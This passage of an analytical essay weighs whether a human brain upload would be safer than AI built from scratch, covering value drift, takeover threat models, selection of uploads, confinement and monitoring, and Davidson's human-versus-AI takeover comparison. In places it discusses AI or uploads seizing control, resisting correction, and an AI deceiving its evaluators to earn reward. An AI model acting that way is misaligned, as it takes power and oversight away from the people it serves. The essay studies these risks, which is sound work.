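The upload would also have a motive to resist drift in her values. If she wants to cure malaria, she can see that a future self who has lost interest will not cure it, so she has a reason to protect that interest when she edits herself. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. It is probably the best general reason to expect stable values in a mind that understands its own design. But an early upload would not understand hers, and wanting to keep her values would not protect them from side effects she failed to notice.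 People are also less single-minded than this reasoning suggests, and many hope to become someone else, within limits.

An upload's motive to preserve its values protects whatever values it has at the time. If its values shift undetected, it then has a reason to defend the new ones and might refuse to let the old backup overrule them. In Bostrom's scenario, stable values would be harmful, since drift might be the only thing that ever ended a selfish upload's rule.

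### Accidents with good intentions

Even if her values didn't drift, a very kind person given a superhuman mind and left running for millions of subjective years might destroy everyone else by mistake. She might try a physics experiment that was more dangerous than it looked, or conclude that merging all minds into one was for the best. If she ran about 1.5 million times faster than the people she was talking to, each word they spoke would seem to her to take a week, so she might well stop consulting them.

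The reply to worries about human fallibility is that a mind with vastly superhuman intelligence would also be far better at foreseeing risks and thinking through what it ought to do, so fallibility alone is a weak reason to expect a catastrophe. But most human mistakes are survivable because no human has the power to rearrange a solar system. To keep the total risk of a fatal accident below 1 per cent over a million subjective years, the upload would have to keep the average risk below about one in 100 million per year.

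That standard is severe, in large part because it covers such a long time. At 1,000 times human speed, a million subjective years take a thousand calendar years, which is enough time to build in precautions, and an upload who had prevented all rivals from arising would have no need to hurry. The first few years seem more dangerous, because her power would be growing faster than her experience of using it. Uploading and improving several different people together would give some protection, since one of them might object to the experiment, but they would have to remain different enough to disagree and close enough in power for the objection to have an effect.

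### Change that the upload approves of

A reader of *Alignment as uploading with more steps* objected that a fast copy would diverge. The author replied that people's values change over a lifetime and most people don't think of this as a loss. The reader was not persuaded, and roughly estimated that 70 per cent of the approval people feel for their past changes is a tautology, since they judge by the values they now hold. Another 20 per cent is rationalisation, and only 10 per cent reflects real continuity, meaning that the earlier self would have agreed if asked. The reader thought that after a few hundred years, a future self might be horrifying.

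The reader then suggested that a five-year-old would probably want the adult to spend much more on sweets and toys. The author, who had wanted to play with swords at that age and still did, doubted that children were a fair test, because minds become more stable once they mature. The reader answered that even adults are bad at predicting what they will want in ten years.

The reader has the stronger case under the definition of value drift, because the earlier mind's judgment is the one that counts. An upload's satisfaction with what it has become is almost no evidence that it kept its values, since a badly corrupted upload would be satisfied too. If someone had saved the first version of the upload, asking it about the changes could give a better answer.

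Much ordinary moral progress would fail a strict test, however. In the comments on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the reader who favoured brain mapping pointed out that every generation leaves the world to people whose decisions it can't foresee, and nobody demands proof that their values will be stable. The essay's author replied that we more or less know our successors will have our values because they are human. That assurance applies to an upload when it is first made, but each large edit weakens it.

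The original person may not have a single verdict. In the discussion of *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the author doubted that one person's values always settle into a single equilibrium, and guessed that the outcome depends on the person's surroundings. The same person might come to approve of quite different futures depending on what they read first and whom they talked to, and whoever runs an upload's computer decides both.

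## If one person's values survived intact, would everyone else be safe?

If the copying and editing go perfectly, then after a thousand subjective years the upload still wants exactly what the original person wanted, as in Bostrom's scenario. Whether she is aligned with humanity then depends on what that person wanted for everyone else.

Having human values is different from being aligned with them. People confuse the two because both involve "human values", but *3. Uploading* calls it "flat out, dangerously false" that the first implies the second. People with human desires don't necessarily serve other people's, which is why societies have locks and police. The essay describes a truly aligned agent as one with no self-interested desires, which would want to survive only so that it could go on helping. Even devoted parents fall short of that standard, but it is stricter than safety requires.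 People could live well under a ruler who was no saint, provided she left them enough resources and freedom, so safety depends on how much an ordinary person with unlimited power would leave them.

### Small differences and unlimited power

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) asked whether people's values differ enough to make them as dangerous to one another as a badly designed AI would be. He started from an argument by Yudkowsky about the stock example of a dangerous AI, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. Yudkowsky argues that an AI with goals much closer to ours could be almost as bad.

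One premise is that value is fragile, meaning a future can lose nearly all its worth if a single ingredient is missing. A mind with no objection to boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever, and a mind indifferent to reality might shut everybody in a pleasant simulation. Carlsmith relays the researcher Katja Grace's point that these are rather specific omissions, which don't show that every small change would ruin the future.

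Another premise, known as extremal Goodhart, explains how small errors might grow. Two sets of goals can lead to the same actions in everyday life but to different ones when somebody pursues them to the limit. The blogger Scott Alexander compared this to the railway lines around San Francisco, which share the track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then run to different towns. Nearly all moral systems approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, because people built them to fit the same familiar cases. An upload that can rearrange galaxies would face choices far outside those cases, where moral systems may no longer agree.

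The argument also assumes that thinking harder won't make diverging goals converge again. An engineer with false beliefs about bridges will see her bridge fall down, but a mind with unusual goals gets no comparable correction. It can make its goals perfectly consistent, and they could still be almost anything. Finally, the argument assumes that someone or something will gain control of the future and steer it very strongly toward one set of goals.

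None of these premises is specific to machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content to repeat the best experience endlessly or to live in a simulation. Judging by Yudkowsky's examples, their ideal futures would be close to worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian might empty it to prevent all suffering.

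Selfishness is a more ordinary source of conflict. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described human goals as sharing one structure but containing the variable "I", which each person fills in with their own name. Even two copies of one egoist could therefore be rivals, so similarity between brains is less reassuring than it seems.

The argument leads to an absurd conclusion. If every difference in values is fatal, nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even herself next week, since a book or a love affair might have changed her values slightly. This is the "deeper atheism" of the title, a lack of faith in any values except one's own at this moment. Carlsmith himself thought that a great many humans would create futures far better than one full of paperclips, though he offered this as his opinion and didn't argue for it at length. The absurd conclusion is a reason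 to doubt the premises. The weakest is probably that small differences always become large ones, though rejecting it doesn't show which differences would stay small.

### Where the argument might fail

Carlsmith said that nobody had yet defended the convenient empirical hypothesis that people would agree if they knew more and thought for longer. His readers disagreed about it in a LessWrong thread that opens with the comment *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*. One quoted Yudkowsky's earlier view that even a psychopath shares a moral frame of reference with other people if he would take a pill to cure himself once fully informed. Another doubted that a psychopath would end up wanting paperclips, but still expected to be unhappy in the world the psychopath would choose, or not to exist in it.

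A third reader suggested that people's grand moral theories are mostly rationalisations. If so, an amplified human would drop a theory when it clashed with the basic instincts that most of us share. This would reduce the danger from a negative utilitarian who wants an empty universe, but it would do little about selfishness, which is one of those instincts.

Values can also overlap because some of them refer to other people's. If the upload wants her neighbour to have whatever he wants, she doesn't need to share his tastes, and the harder she pursues her own goals, the more he gets of his. One reader considered this the main reason for optimism about one human ruling others, but admitted that long reflection might weaken such concern for others and that much depends on picking the right person. The concern also has to extend to strangers, and most people care much less about the wishes of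 someone on another continent than about what their family and friends want.

Weak concern for strangers might be enough to keep them safe if the upload's own wants are easy to satisfy. Suppose she gives 99 per cent of the weight to her own projects and 1 per cent to everyone else's, and has 100 billion stars to divide. The division she would prefer depends on how quickly extra stars lose value.

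| How she values extra stars | Share she leaves to others | Stars for others |
|---|---|---|
| Each star is worth as much as the last | None | 0 |
| Value rises with the square root of the number of stars | 0.01 per cent | About 10 million |
| Value rises with the logarithm of the number of stars | 1 per cent | 1 billion |
| Her own projects gain nothing beyond 1,000 stars, but other people's still do | Nearly all | Nearly 100 billion |

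These figures are only illustrative, but they show that how far the ruler's values differ from other people's may matter less than the shape of her wants. In the first row, others would get nothing even if she gave their projects 49 per cent of the weight. In the other rows, a mostly selfish upload would leave them far more than humanity has now.

*3. Uploading* argues against expecting a dictator to settle for a virtual palace with virtual servants. Human appetites for food and comfort do run out, but people also want security, admiration, real palaces for their living relatives, and the ability to make others behave as they think right. Satisfying some of these wants would take very few stars but greatly restrict other people's freedom. An upload who wanted universal obedience could give away nearly all her territory and still leave nobody free. The essay adds that dictators almost never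 retire, because they have made too many enemies to step down safely. That reason wouldn't apply to a transcending upload, since her enemies couldn't hurt her.

People whose goals conflict can also make deals. One reader imagined a world where everyone wants plenty of tasty food and nobody minds if others starve. By the strict standard, each person is as bad as a paperclip maximiser from the others' point of view. They could still all agree to build a machine that feeds everybody, because each person only needs the machine to include their values, not to follow theirs alone.

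Another reader argued that population growth adds people with different values and doesn't usually make the rest worse off. Even selfish bakers sell bread, and selfish people avoid fraud because they are likely to get caught. Both examples depend on people having something to trade or a reason to fear punishment. If one person already owns the feeding machine and can't be punished, she has no selfish reason to feed anyone else.

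Carlsmith therefore came to see alignment as partly a problem about the balance of power. Societies have checks and balances partly because nobody knows what their neighbours would do as absolute rulers. But he did not think dividing power is enough by itself, because a world with several great powers could still be terrible for weaker people if none of those powers cared about them.

### Does power corrupt?

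So far, the upload's values have stayed fixed while her power grew. A common objection is that power makes people worse. One reader in the LessWrong thread argued that people are moral because they know they are fragile and may need mercy themselves. An invulnerable upload would lose that reason to be good. She might then behave worse without any change in her values. If someone keeps her promises only because she fears the consequences of breaking them, a perfect copy of her with nothing to fear will start breaking them.

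Yudkowsky made a different claim in 2001, that over many generations natural selection would favour people who seek power and sincerely believe that they seek it for everyone's benefit. He imagined four hunter-gatherers of equal ability who want to lead their tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and promises only to do as well as anyone else. The third also wants to serve, and honestly but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her abilities. The third wins the most support because people are good at spotting lies, and he can make the grandest promises without lying.

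On this account, power need not change the candidate, because he was already mistaken about himself. He would pass a lie detector, which makes it harder to choose whom to upload. But the support for this account is an evolutionary argument with an invented example. It plausibly explains a familiar sort of politician, but it doesn't show how many people are like that or how badly they would behave once nobody could remove them.

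Yudkowsky made a more hopeful point in the same work, that "Human selfishness has boundaries" because other instincts limit it. Becoming a threat to society was often a bad strategy even for our ancestors, and he thought evolved minds were too complex to run blindly to extremes. He also argued that human friendship often outlasts its usefulness. An upload might therefore stay loyal to old friends she no longer needed. But these instincts evolved among people of roughly equal strength, and it is harder to see what they would do for billions of people she has never met.

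History seems to support the pessimists. According to *3. Uploading*, hardly any autocrats have been well aligned with the people they ruled. The essay concedes that autocrats may be a biased sample, since someone who fights their way to the top of a state is unlikely to be typical. A laboratory could instead choose to upload someone who had never sought power.

Sudden wealth is another imperfect comparison. One reader in the LessWrong thread cited a British lottery winner who spent his millions on drugs and parties as a sign of what most people really want. Others replied that one tabloid story proves very little, and that he had reportedly given his mother, aunt and sister £1 million each. At most, the anecdote illustrates the familiar tendency to be generous towards one's own family.

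Psychologists can avoid the problem of self-selected rulers by giving ordinary volunteers authority over other people in a laboratory. These experiments can show whether a little power makes people more selfish. They are weak evidence about an upload, because the volunteers know that an experimenter is watching and that their authority will end within hours.

The most convincing worry about power applies even to people with good motives. One reader, who distrusted even their own present self, said they only knew how to make moral progress among equals who could argue back. An upload with no equals would not have to answer anyone's objections.

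### Choosing the person

If the result depends so heavily on one person's character, it seems sensible to choose that person carefully. *Uploading Brain into Computer*, by Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), treats this as a practical selection problem and compares it to deciding what sort of god we would like to have. Like Bostrom, they assumed that the upload inherits the original's personality. They looked for guidance in how institutions have chosen judges, astronauts and DNA donors.

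Feygin and colleagues would choose an informed volunteer aged between 21 and 65. The upper limit comes from the rules for airline pilots. Project staff and their families may not apply, because they might feel pressured to volunteer and their colleagues couldn't be objective. Shulman expected a private firm to do nearly the opposite. The candidate should be averse to conflict, good at relationships, happy with life over a long period, and a competent researcher. Feygin and colleagues also recommended a training period like NASA's, so the selectors could get to know the candidates and anyone with doubts could withdraw in time. They advised against choosing the candidate by popular election.

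The candidate's proposed ideal values come from a standard list of ten that social scientists use to compare cultures. She should score high on benevolence and universalism and low on power and tradition. Benevolence on this list means concern for people one often meets, which is the partiality that worried Carlsmith. Only universalism covers the welfare of all people and of nature, so it should probably count for much more than the rest.

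Requiring her to be happy would do little to exclude people who want to dominate others, and might favour the ambitious. In the cited research, happiness went with achievement, stimulation and self-direction, and had little connection with valuing power. Aversion to conflict has a similar weakness. It leads people with ordinary abilities to compromise, but an all-powerful upload could also avoid arguments by preventing anyone from starting them.

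The accuracy of any test would also be hard to check. Suppose one applicant in ten would become a tyrant, and the selectors reject nine tyrants in ten but also a fifth of the safe applicants. Of every 100 applicants, one tyrant and 72 safe people remain, so someone picked at random has about a 1.4 per cent chance of being a tyrant. If half the tyrants pass because they sincerely deceive themselves, the chance rises to about 6.5 per cent. Nobody could know beforehand which figure was closer, because no one has held this kind of power. A reader in the LessWrong thread guessed that some people could be trusted with absolute power, but that nobody could have identified them in advance.

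In a 2025 online exchange, the author who had defended uploads against worries about drift proposed selecting the first few batches for philosophical competence, so that early mistakes about values would not become permanent. A critic replied that many people would object because the candidates' views would not represent humanity's. The critic thought that philosophically competent people are much more likely than others to be atheists. The criteria of Feygin and colleagues have the same drawback, since requiring a low score on tradition would exclude a large part of the world's religious population.

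The critic also asked why the first uploads would admit anybody else once they had gained power. The author couldn't guarantee that they would, but promised not to become a singleton if uploaded, and to try to include many "rationalists", members of the online community to which both belonged, in the second batch. This was surely sincere, but it suggests that a well-meaning person might begin with people who think as they do, leaving the rest of humanity dependent on those already uploaded to let them in.

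### Many uploads and their votes

If many people were uploaded at once, nobody would have to find the one trustworthy person. If 1 per cent of people would be cruel rulers, a single upload chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of being cruel. Among 100 uploads chosen at random, the chance that at least one is cruel is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include someone dangerous, and is safer only if the decent members can restrain that person.

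Uploads with different values can cooperate while they remain roughly equal in power. Yudkowsky noted that cooperation benefits approximate equals whatever their goals, because each can help or hurt the others. Uploads might not stay equal for long, since the first to find a good way of enhancing herself could become far more powerful than the rest. *3. Uploading* gives the example of someone who raises her IQ to 1,000 and is still helpless against a new Stalin who has reached 10,000. It argues that only an aligned superintelligence, acting as police and courts, could keep order among minds so unequal. That would require someone to solve the alignment problem first.

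Equality among the uploads would not by itself protect people who have not been uploaded. A hundred powerful uploads might bargain fairly with one another and divide up the world, while everyone else has nothing to bargain with. Outsiders would be safer if each upload cared about a different group of them, which is a practical reason to choose people from many countries and religions, not just the hundred best philosophers.

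A society of uploads would also need new voting rules, because copying is easy. In a country with 100 million voters, an upload with slightly more than 100 million copies could win every election without breaking any existing law.

*3. Uploading* proposes the rule "One Upload, One Vote". Every vote belongs to an original biological person. If uploading destroys the brain, the upload inherits that person's vote and shares it with any copies she makes. If the original survives, she shares her vote with her uploads. Copying then brings no extra votes, and nobody has to decide whether two copies are different enough to count as two people.

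The rule becomes harder to defend as the copies diverge. After fifty years apart, two copies may have different careers, friends and politics, but each still has half a vote. With a million copies, each has a millionth of a vote, so a being with a full adult mind has practically no say in the laws that govern her. A fairer rule might let copies earn votes slowly as they grow apart, but then an upload could create new voters by copying herself and waiting, as she could by having children.

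The essay applies the same rule to moral worth, so that all the copies together count once when people add up welfare. This is much less plausible, because it would imply that torturing a million copies is no worse than torturing one. Society could limit copies' votes because of what copying does to elections and still count each copy's suffering in full.

A voting rule also needs someone to enforce it, so it would do nothing about an upload who had already seized control. It could stop an upload from taking power through elections, but her copies could still earn money, lobby and influence how other people vote.

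### What restraint would do to the upload

Since nobody can be sure of choosing the right person, a careful project would want to confine and monitor its first upload. A reader of *3. Uploading* went further, suggesting that scientists with full access to an emulated brain could edit, watch and control it, which might make it safer than an unfamiliar AI. The reader called this "pretty dystopian" but would accept it if humanity's survival depended on it.

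In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagined such a programme applied to Emma, an emulation whom a company creates and tests until it considers her safe. The company resets her memory, punishes unwanted thoughts, deletes failed versions and stages fake chances to escape. They identified ten ways this would plausibly wrong her: her creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement.

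Emma is a composite of thousands of brains, so she did not exist before the company made her and could not have agreed to anything beforehand. An upload of one volunteer, however, remembers agreeing, and her consent would make some forms of restraint easier to justify than others.

| Restraint | Wrong | What a volunteer's advance consent might change |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computers | Confinement | A good deal, if there is a fixed end date |
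| Constant reading of her thoughts | Surveillance | A good deal, if she knows about it |
| Staged chances to escape | Deception | Something, since she can agree to surprise tests |
| Deletion of copies that fail | Destruction | Little, if the copy wants to live |
| Removal of dangerous wishes | Brainwashing | Little, since her later approval may be a result of the editing |

Consent would not solve the whole problem. Bradley and Saad pointed out that consent must be informed, which is difficult when safety depends on deceiving the upload, and that someone has to know whether she still consents as her mind changes. A volunteer in a medical trial can normally withdraw, but letting an upload withdraw would mean releasing the mind the restraints were meant to contain.

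The company might claim that destroying Emma is self-defence. Bradley and Saad answered that she poses no immediate threat during most of her testing, and compared destroying her to assassinating innocent scientists because they could misuse their skills. The company also created the danger. The defence would be much stronger against an upload who had started to seize other people's computers, but by then it might be too late to restrain the upload.

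They were also not persuaded that mistreating Emma is the lesser evil because a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. If every company reasons that way, their fear creates the race they use as an excuse. They did not rule out restraining her, but thought the burden of proof was heavy, even for someone who gives only a 1 per cent chance that an emulation has interests comparable to a human's, since nobody lets airlines impose risks that high on their passengers.

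A project could run the upload at ordinary human speed, in a single copy, without enhancing her intelligence. This restraint would do the most to prevent a takeover, and it may also be one of the easiest to defend. Bradley and Saad counted holding back a mind's development as a wrong, and in Emma's case the company takes away abilities she has already gained. But the original person never had a thousand copies or thought a thousand times faster, so an upload denied these loses nothing she had before the scan. If the law set the same limits for every upload, they would resemble a speed limit more than a prison. She would still have a strong complaint if the project also locked her in. The limits would also last only as long as everyone with enough computers to exceed them obeyed them.

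## Is an upload safer than an AI built from scratch?

In the 2002 paper where he warned of a take-over by an upload, Bostrom also hinted that uploading might be the better way to reach superintelligence. In the policy section, he recommended "differential technological development", which means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them, since nobody can completely ban a profitable technology. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because superintelligence would shorten the period between the first destructive nanorobots and a defence against them. His main exception was that nanotechnology might be worth having first if it is important to reach superintelligence "via uploading rather than through artificial intelligence", because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

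He didn't explain why uploading might be important, or say whether he thought it was. The exception would also bring forward the technology whose misuse he ranked as the most likely cause of extinction. Uploading would have to be much safer than AI to justify that risk.

### The case for starting with a human

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered why an upload might be safer than an AI built from scratch. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he discussed three possible advantages of emulations and had doubts about all of them.

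A new upload is plausibly easier to predict than an unfamiliar machine, because people already know a lot about how humans behave. But a transcending upload would have modified itself heavily, and nobody has experience with minds like that. Engineers can design an AI so that people can understand it, but the large trained networks of recent years are very hard to understand.

An emulation might also have human motives, but Bostrom, too, worried that these might be harder to copy than the ability to do a job. According to The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, a good enough emulation would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality, but cruder technology would probably produce "a distorted human-ish mind" first.

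The remaining advantage is that the transition might be slower, which would give people more time to keep control. Bostrom counted the greater chance of several competing powers as a drawback, but it is a reason to favor uploads for anyone who mainly fears takeover by a single upload.

Chalmers examined the argument from motives in more detail, dividing future AI into human-based AI, meaning extended or emulated humans, and all other AI. He expected human-based systems to keep the basic values of the people they came from, though some less basic values would change with their circumstances. For example, someone who values self-preservation might care more about emulations than about biological people once she is an emulation herself, even if she was copied without error and her basic values stayed the same.

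An AI built from scratch might wipe out humanity without being hostile. Chalmers imagined one that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and thought that humans could not expect to survive it in the long run. Very few people are neutral about whether humanity exists, so starting from a human makes one large class of failures less likely. Chalmers added that we at least understand human imperfections well.

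He wrote that the risks "may be correspondingly smaller" with human-based AI, and his list of maxims begins with "Human-based AI first (if possible)". He was judging from human self-interest, and he thought the moral argument could go either way if the alternative were to create an objectively better species. He also considered it unrealistic to deter all other AI research, so his next maxim was to give other AIs human-friendly values if human-based AI did not come first.

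All this assumes that a mind's origins continue to matter as it becomes more intelligent. Chalmers contrasted David Hume's view that a perfectly rational being could have any values with Immanuel Kant's view that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right and greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an upload and an AI might both become more moral as they improved, and it would matter much less which came first. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain.

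### What else comes with a human brain

Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) reviewed ways that brain research might make AI safer in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They found humans an attractive model, in part because evolution has equipped the human brain for cooperation and life in society. But they pointed out that humans fight wars, rely on misleading mental shortcuts, favour their own family, party or race, and often fail to cooperate with outsiders. A straightforward copy of the brain would reproduce these faults along with its strengths. The aggression and appetite for power behind many wars would be especially dangerous in an upload that nobody could stop.

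Mineault and colleagues did not think copying an exemplary person would solve the problem. Even choosing Gandhi would raise difficult questions about identity and values. They also noted that identical twins can lead very different lives, so a good original would not guarantee a good upload.

A reader of *Superintelligence 27* suggested looking at elephants, which are intelligent, eat only plants and do not make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds, if not thousands, of people a year. The exchange isn't very serious, but any animal's brain evolved to help it survive and reproduce, not to look after humanity.

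Mineault and colleagues proposed copying only the brain's useful features, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation. This might be sensible, but the result would be an AI partly based on the brain, not an upload.

The designers of an AI have more choice about what it wants than the makers of an upload do. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* points out that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and that humans are rarely willing slaves. An upload may well come to hate owners who make her work for them, but an AI need not if its designers succeed in giving it the motives they intended. Chalmers noted that programmers might write an AI's goals directly, but that if they create it through learning, they can influence its values only indirectly, for instance by rewarding certain actions. Today's most capable systems are created through learning, so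 their designers have incomplete control over what these systems want.

### Davidson's case against the human ruler

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) makes the fullest argument that a human ruler might be worse than an AI. It compares an AI that seizes the world with a person or small group that uses AI to seize it, but does not mention uploads. Davidson published it as a rough research note to invite discussion.

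Davidson began by comparing the average human with the average AI. He argued that humans fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI systems of early 2025 were nicer, more patient, more honest and less selfish. He attributed the difference to what each had been rewarded for. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still learn during their lives that subtle selfishness pays. AI developers can try to reward only good behaviour, and can monitor an AI far more closely than anyone can monitor a person. Davidson conceded that this may be hard with a superhuman AI, which might earn its rewards by deceiving the people who judge its work.

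However, the comparison should be between the sort of AI that would take over the world and the sort of human who would, rather than the average human. This makes a large difference. Suppose one person in ten would rule badly, and 80 per cent of these people would seize power given the opportunity, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. If 100 people had the opportunity, eight bad rulers and nine decent ones would take over. Almost half of the rulers would be bad, compared with one in ten of the original group.

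Davidson thought the real selection effect could be very strong. Humans differ enormously in how moral they are, and he expected those who seize power to be unusually high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. He also worried about sadism and revenge, because a vengeful human might keep his enemies alive to hurt them, while an AI with strange values might have no interest in people. Humans are also more likely to make terrible mistakes, for example when dealing with threats, though Davidson accepted that a ruler who followed an AI's advice could do as well as an AI.

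A takeover would also be evidence that the AI had bad values. People know roughly how human values vary, but an AI's values might be almost anything. AIs could therefore have better values than humans on average, while the few that took over had worse ones. Davidson gave two reasons for being less worried about this. He thought whether a mind seizes power depends mainly on how much it respects law, property and other people's freedom, and less on its long-term goals. A takeover would therefore show that training the AI to accept human control had failed, but training it to have good values might have partly succeeded. He also expected AIs to learn much the same concepts as people, and therefore to want things that people would recognise.

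He conceded that many people behave badly because it gets them something, and that a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from mistreating anyone. He also conceded that future AIs might be less kind than the ones he described. Developers would train them largely on automatically scored tasks, such as games and software engineering, which reward finishing the job and using resources well. An AI with mainly those drives might use the future for something almost worthless to humans, though he expected it to keep some concern for them. Overall, he said he was "leaning towards" the view that takeover by an AI would be less bad.

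### The replies

Many readers disagreed in a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One went through the arguments and thought a human takeover would probably be better, but was quite uncertain.

Several objections concerned whether an AI's good behaviour reveals its goals. One reader argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns the reward and keeps its options open. Another pointed out that networks trained by reward have often learned a different goal from the one their trainers intended. Researchers can usually work out the mistake in a simple case, such as a system that learns to spot rulers instead of tumours. This reader suspected that a much more capable system's mistaken goal might make no sense to humans.

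The same reader thought that an AI takeover was far more likely to end in extinction, since almost no competent person wants everybody dead. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this. He argued that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone at will. The first reader answered that the survivors could still hope for a better world, while extinction would end that hope. This is a good argument about a mortal dictator, but it is weaker for an upload because an upload might not die.

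Some readers agreed with Davidson about cruelty. One listed religious dogma, envy, revenge, sexual desire and the wish to preserve a hierarchy among the reasons people hurt each other, and noted that making humans suffer would not help an AI achieve most goals it might have.

The objections give good reasons to doubt Davidson's optimism about AI, particularly where he infers an AI's future values from how it behaves now. They are much weaker against his account of the kind of human who seizes power.

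### How an upload differs from Davidson's ruler

Davidson's ruler depends on an AI that obeys him, whereas a transcending upload is herself the superior mind. She might therefore avoid many of the blunders Davidson feared, if her judgement improved along with her other abilities.

A project can also choose whom to upload. Suppose careful selection reduces the share of uploads who would rule badly from one in ten to one in a hundred. With the same chances of seizing power as before, only about 7 per cent of those who took over would be bad rulers, instead of 47 per cent. But this improvement depends on tests that nobody knows how to validate. An upload who takes over has also shown that she was willing to do so, even if she seemed modest during selection.

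In other respects, an upload is more worrying than a human dictator. One reader of the essay thought people would be safer under a human because humans must sleep, eventually die, and have a single body that others can harm. Another replied that a ruler with powerful AI might overcome all of these limits. An upload is free of them from the start, or at least once she has backup copies on machines she controls.

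One reader argued that a human ruler also needs other people around, whether he wants their love or their fear. Another expected AI companions to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans, so an uncaring dictator would have little use for humans. An upload could also keep company with her own copies or edit out her need for company.

The comparison becomes less clear as the upload changes. A reader wondered whether the result would be good, bad or "just alien and weird" if a human brain took over the world through AI infrastructure. The same question applies to an upload after a thousand edits. If her values have drifted far enough, we can no longer infer much about her from Davidson's evidence about humans, or from the fact that she began as one. His argument is most relevant to an upload who takes over early, while she is still recognisably the person she was.

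### Takeover and bad values together

Davidson compared rulers who had already taken over. Anyone deciding which technology to develop first also needs to know how likely each is to produce a takeover:

Chance of disaster = chance of takeover × chance that the ruler's values are bad

The figures below are only illustrations. In the first two rows, the upload is much more likely than the AI to have acceptable values, but also more likely to take over.

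| Mind | Chance of takeover | Chance of bad values after a takeover | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| AI built from scratch | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Upload under strict limits | 20% | 40% | 8% |

An upload with better values than the AI is therefore not necessarily safer. With these figures, the upload is the safer choice only if her chance of taking over is below 45 per cent. Rules limiting her to human speed and a single copy might do more good than a long search for a volunteer with exceptionally good values.

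It's not obvious whether an upload or an AI built from scratch would be more likely to take over. The AI may be easier to improve and may need much less hardware. But an upload would understand people from the first day, and people might grant an upload freedoms they would refuse an AI. One reader of Davidson's essay thought a human would probably be more frightening than an AI with the same amount of power. The reader still considered AI the greater danger because biology doesn't limit its power, but that reason would also apply to a transcending upload.

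The second number in the formula must be the chance of bad values given that a takeover has happened, which is easy to confuse with the chance that a typical upload or AI has bad values. Another reader pointed out that the difficulty of aligning AI affects both how likely AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over and a 40 per cent chance of bad values if it does, so the chance of disaster is 2 per cent. If it is hard, the AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over and its values are certain to be bad, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. The overall chance is the average of the two, 26 per cent. Averaging the chance of takeover and the chance of bad values separately, then multiplying them, would give only about 19 per cent, because it ignores the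 fact that takeover is more likely when bad values are also more likely.

The formula also treats all disasters as equally bad. Suppose an AI with bad values destroys everything worth having, while a selfish upload preserves half of it. Her 20 per cent chance of disaster would be as bad as a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. But if one in twenty of the bad uploads is a sadist whose world is ten times as bad as losing everything, that 10 per cent rises to 19.5, slightly worse than the AI's 18. A small chance of extreme cruelty can cancel most of the benefit of human values, so Davidson's point about revenge and sadism matters even if such people are rare.

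### If AI arrives later anyway

Uploads would not remove the danger from AI if somebody later built an AI. The world would have to survive the arrival of uploads and then the arrival of AI, which *Superintelligence 27* calls the second transition. The chance of surviving both is the product of the two chances.

Suppose the arrival of uploads carries a 10 per cent risk and AI carries an 18 per cent risk whether or not uploads come first. If uploads come first, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.82, or about 26 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if AI comes directly. Having uploads first would reduce the total only if it lowered the later risk from AI to below about 9 per cent, half the assumed level.

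Having uploads first might make the later transition to AI safer. Bostrom expected this second transition to be less explosive, since uploads would already be fast and numerous when AI arrived. The minds in control would also be closer to the AI in ability, which probably makes it easier to control. Trusted people could run as fast copies and check an AI's decisions at a speed and cost that no biological supervisor could match. Companies might feel less pressure to build AI if uploads could already do much of the work. Society would also have some practice at policing large computers, from dealing with uploaded criminals and with people who held uploads captive on private servers.

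Some of these effects could also go the other way. A world full of uploads might build far more computing hardware and do research much faster, which could bring AI sooner. Rapid social change might leave governments less able to regulate AI. If one selfish upload had already taken over, the world would depend on her to handle AI well, with nobody able to correct her.

Trying to develop uploads first might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which follows the brain's general principles without copying any particular person. *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* describes brain research as likely to spill over into this kind of AI. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, thought it would be good to achieve whole brain emulation before AI designed from the ground up, but noted that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the least safe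 of the three. It could be messy and hard to understand, like a brain, without having any actual person's values. Mineault and colleagues hope to avoid this by choosing carefully which of the brain's features to borrow, but a company in a race might borrow whatever worked.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubt that humans can solve the AI control problem, and who worry less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world with several powers. It also makes more sense if emulation and AI are likely to arrive around the same time, presumably because a modest push could then change which comes first.

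## Could uploads still come before human-level AI?

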